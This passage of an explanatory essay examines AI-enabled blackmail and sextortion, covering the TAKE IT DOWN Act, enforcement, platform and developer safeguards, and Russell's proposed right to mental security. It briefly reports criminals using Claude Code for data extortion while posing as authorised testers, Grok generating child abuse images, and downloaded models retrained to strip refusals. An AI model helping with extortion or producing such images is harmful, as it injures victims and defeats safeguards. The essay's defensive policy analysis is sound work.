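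The Act covers real images and "digital forgeries". A forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or any other technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. An obvious fake falls outside this definition, even though it might frighten a teenager. When the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the content is not a matter of public concern.

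A blackmailer can break this law without publishing anything, because it also covers threats to publish for the purpose of "intimidation, coercion, extortion, or to create mental distress". A demand for more images therefore counts as well as a demand for money. The maximum prison terms are:

| Offence | Real image | Fabricated image |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing, adult victim | 2 years | 2 years |
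| Publishing, victim under 18 | 3 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish, adult victim | 2 years | 18 months |
| Threatening to publish, victim under 18 | 3 years | 30 months |

The lower maximum penalties for threats with fabricated images are odd, since a victim has just as much to fear if their family will believe the picture is real. The Act also doesn't define "publish", so courts may have to decide whether it covers sending a picture privately to someone's family or employer, which blackmailers often threaten to do.

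The second part of the Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process. A victim submits a signed request that identifies the image and states that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that fail to comply.

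The removal duty comes late for a blackmail victim. It begins only after the image is online, but the blackmailer's power comes from the victim's fear of what will happen before anyone can remove it. The duty also excludes email, so it doesn't cover a picture sent to an employer. At best, victims may be less frightened if they know that a public post will probably disappear within two days.

British law is clearer about bluffs. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to threaten to share an intimate image, including a fabricated one, and prosecutors need not prove that the image exists. The offence can therefore apply to mass emails in which spammers claim to have videos they never made. In the European Union, a 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing manipulated sexual images without consent, and threatening to do so in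 order to coerce someone.

### The first convictions

James Strahler, from Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was apparently the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The same Ohio prosecutors reported in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images. He also demanded nude photos from their mothers, threatening to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. This was extortion with fabricated material, although he wanted images instead of money.

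404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported in September that Strahler was sentenced to 15 years. The length of his sentence is a poor measure of the new law's severity, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years.

Other enforcement has focused on publication. Around the Act's first anniversary, federal prosecutors charged two men with posting thousands of fabricated sexual images and videos (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*). In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of such images and videos (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries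 of Famous Women*). The FTC warned a dozen websites in May to comply with the removal rules. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a complaints site if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline.

These actions show that prosecutors use the Act, but they are poor evidence that it deters extortion. Strahler harassed people he knew, and did so from the district where police arrested him. A stranger who extorts money from abroad is much harder to catch.

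### What AI developers can detect

When a criminal uses a model through a company's service, every request goes to that company's computers, so the company can interfere with data collection, the search for secrets and the writing of threats. After finding GTG-2002, a data-extortion campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and shared technical indicators with partners. It also began developing a second detection method and a classifier, a program that automatically flags this kind of activity.

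The campaign may have reached 17 organisations before these measures were in place. Anthropic's report contains no test of the classifier, and the company expected such crimes to become more common despite its precautions. Searching for blackmail material is also hard to distinguish from legitimate work. Lawyers search large collections of emails for evidence of misconduct, and security testers break into systems with the owner's permission. GTG-2002's operator exploited this by claiming to be an authorised tester.

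Detection sometimes leads to arrests. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce child sexual abuse material. Some of the arrests followed reports from X, Musk's social network. But Grok had already produced the images, and better safeguards in the model might have prevented that harm.

When criminals download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer can't see their requests or ban them, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. In the Enron experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could reliably find the affair, so at that time one company's monitoring might have been a serious obstacle. Downloadable models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many standard tests, so criminals probably no longer need a monitored model to search a stolen mailbox.

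Monitoring may still make break-ins harder, since criminals attacking a well-defended network have more reason to want the strongest models. It is less useful against fabricated images. Strahler's phone had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, so a ban from any one of them would hardly have stopped him.

### Platforms and private messages

Many blackmailers contact their victims through social media, so platforms could stop some of them with tools that detect the language of extortion. These tools can recognise well-known coercion scripts, but Australia's online safety regulator found that many companies had declined to fix serious gaps in their use of them, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). The regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, most often naming Instagram and WhatsApp. Apple and Google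 also had significant gaps in detection, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse*.

Script detection should work best against people who copy their threats. Scammers in Nigeria share blackmail scripts openly, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). A language model can write a different message to every victim, which would defeat a simple search for known phrases. The threat and the demand would be harder to hide from another language model that scans the conversation.

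The Associated Press (AP) criticised TikTok's decision in 2025 to let users exchange images in direct messages. Reports of financial sextortion on TikTok then rose sharply, according to data from a Canadian hotline. TikTok replied that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, and that its messages are less attractive to criminals because they are not end-to-end encrypted. The timing makes the criticism plausible, though sextortion was increasing elsewhere too.

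The second choice was end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Meta finished making it the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024, and said it had waited until it had safety features that work with encryption. US companies must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but they can't report material that encryption hides from them. NCMEC says encryption contributed to a 19% drop in reports in 2024. In Senate testimony, NCMEC's Coffren (2025) also blamed reduced reporting by a handful of platforms.

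If a platform encrypts messages so that it can't read them, a hacker who breaks into its servers can't easily read them either. This makes it harder to collect private messages for automated blackmail, but it also makes it easier to send threats undetected. Software on the victim's phone could check incoming messages for threats without giving up the protection of encryption, as long as it didn't send the messages elsewhere.

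Victims can also act before an image appears online. An FTC notice that Hays Post (2026) reprinted points them to StopNCII, a service for adults. It creates a digital fingerprint of an image on the victim's device and gives only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can block matching uploads. Blocking an upload addresses the threat more directly than removing the image after 48 hours. But the victim needs a copy of the image, and a criminal who makes fakes can generate a different one.

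National figures show little sign that these safeguards have reduced the crime. Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) counted an average of 812 sextortion reports a week to NCMEC in the last year of its data, which ended in 2023. By August 2026, NCMEC had received more than 40,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors that year, or at least 1,100 a week. The counts are not strictly comparable, and better detection can increase reports, but any effect of the safeguards has been too small to stop the growth.

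### Leaving less to find

Data protection hinders the first two steps, collecting data and finding compromising material. It may be the best defence against blackmail that uses true secrets, because reading stolen data is now so easy that obtaining it is probably the harder part.

EU data protection law already requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Deleted records can't leak in a later breach. But some sensitive records have to be kept, such as the notes a psychotherapy company like Vastaamo needs to treat patients, and for those records security matters more than deletion. Penalties may also come too late. Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo €608,000 in 2021, when the company was already bankrupt and the patients' records were public.

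Individuals can also protect themselves by using a separate account only for a compromising subject. Experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that such an account is hard to connect to its owner. Opening one does little for people who have already posted for years under one pseudonym, since others may have copied the posts. It also does not protect against fabricated images.

### Paying, reporting and reaching the criminal

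Britain's National Crime Agency tells sextortion victims not to pay, to stop replying and to keep the messages as evidence. This is sound advice for the individual, since a blackmailer who has been paid can still break their promise.

Refusing to pay also deprives a learning system of its reward, which hinders Russell's fourth step. Refusal is less likely to put the criminals out of business. Nearly all the Vastaamo patients refused to pay, and many still suffered. Bluffing emails cost so little to send that some spammers would profit even if almost everyone refused.

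Frightened victims who seek help can also become targets again. In October 2026, at the FTC's request, a federal court temporarily halted a business that sold help to sextortion victims (FTC, 2026). The agency alleges that the business misled victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

The police can rarely investigate a private threat that nobody reports, which is why the London workshop rated blackmail as hard to defeat. A victim's silence also helps the criminal reach other people, because the platform has no complaint that would justify banning the account and the payment company has no reason to freeze the money. Someone blackmailed over an affair has to tell at least one stranger about the affair to report the crime, so a confidential way to report might help more than longer prison terms.

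When victims do report, the criminal may be in another country. The FBI has traced many sextortion cases to Nigeria, where it needs local police to make arrests. The AP found that criminals there move money through gift cards and PayPal accounts that others hold for them. PayPal said it had deleted three such accounts that the AP identified. Payment companies can act without an extradition, but criminals can presumably replace the accounts quickly. US officials have asked, but not required, technology companies to cut scammers off from American services, as Kinetz reported in *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

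### Russell's right to mental security

In the same chapter as his warning about blackmail, Russell suggests a broader protection, a right to mental security, or the right to live in "a largely true information environment". He would add it to the "security of person" that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already promises. He argues that people are very vulnerable to fabricated recordings because they tend to believe what they see and hear.

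Russell acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the right to impart information through any media and does not require the information to be true. Democracies have been reluctant to ban falsehoods on matters of public concern because a government with that power could use it against its critics. He cites Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which required platforms to remove certain hate speech and fake news and which critics called unworkable and undemocratic.

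Russell does think it should be possible to penalise people for making fake audio and video recordings of real people, just as many countries penalise recording phone calls without permission. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a much narrower version of this idea. It covers only intimate images, and it punishes people for publishing them or threatening to do so, not for creating them. Its exception for matters of public concern avoids part of the problem Russell describes, and a threat to publish a fake nude of a private person has little claim to free speech protection.

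The removal rules are harder to defend on these grounds. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful image online, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Platforms therefore have a reason to delete first and investigate later. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) describes the law as a sweeping restriction on online speech that Congress passed with minimal debate. Some wrongful removals may be acceptable if blackmail victims get images taken down faster, but people could use the same process to suppress pictures they merely dislike.

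A right to mental security would not help someone whose secret is true. Revealing a real affair makes the spouse's information more accurate, and a victim who pays the blackmailer keeps the spouse misinformed. That victim needs a right to privacy, which protects personal information whether or not it is true. Even for fabricated images, a largely true information environment has a drawback, because a fake is most frightening when people trust what they see. If everyone doubted such pictures, as Scott Alexander expected them to in the case of politicians, the blackmailer would have little leverage.
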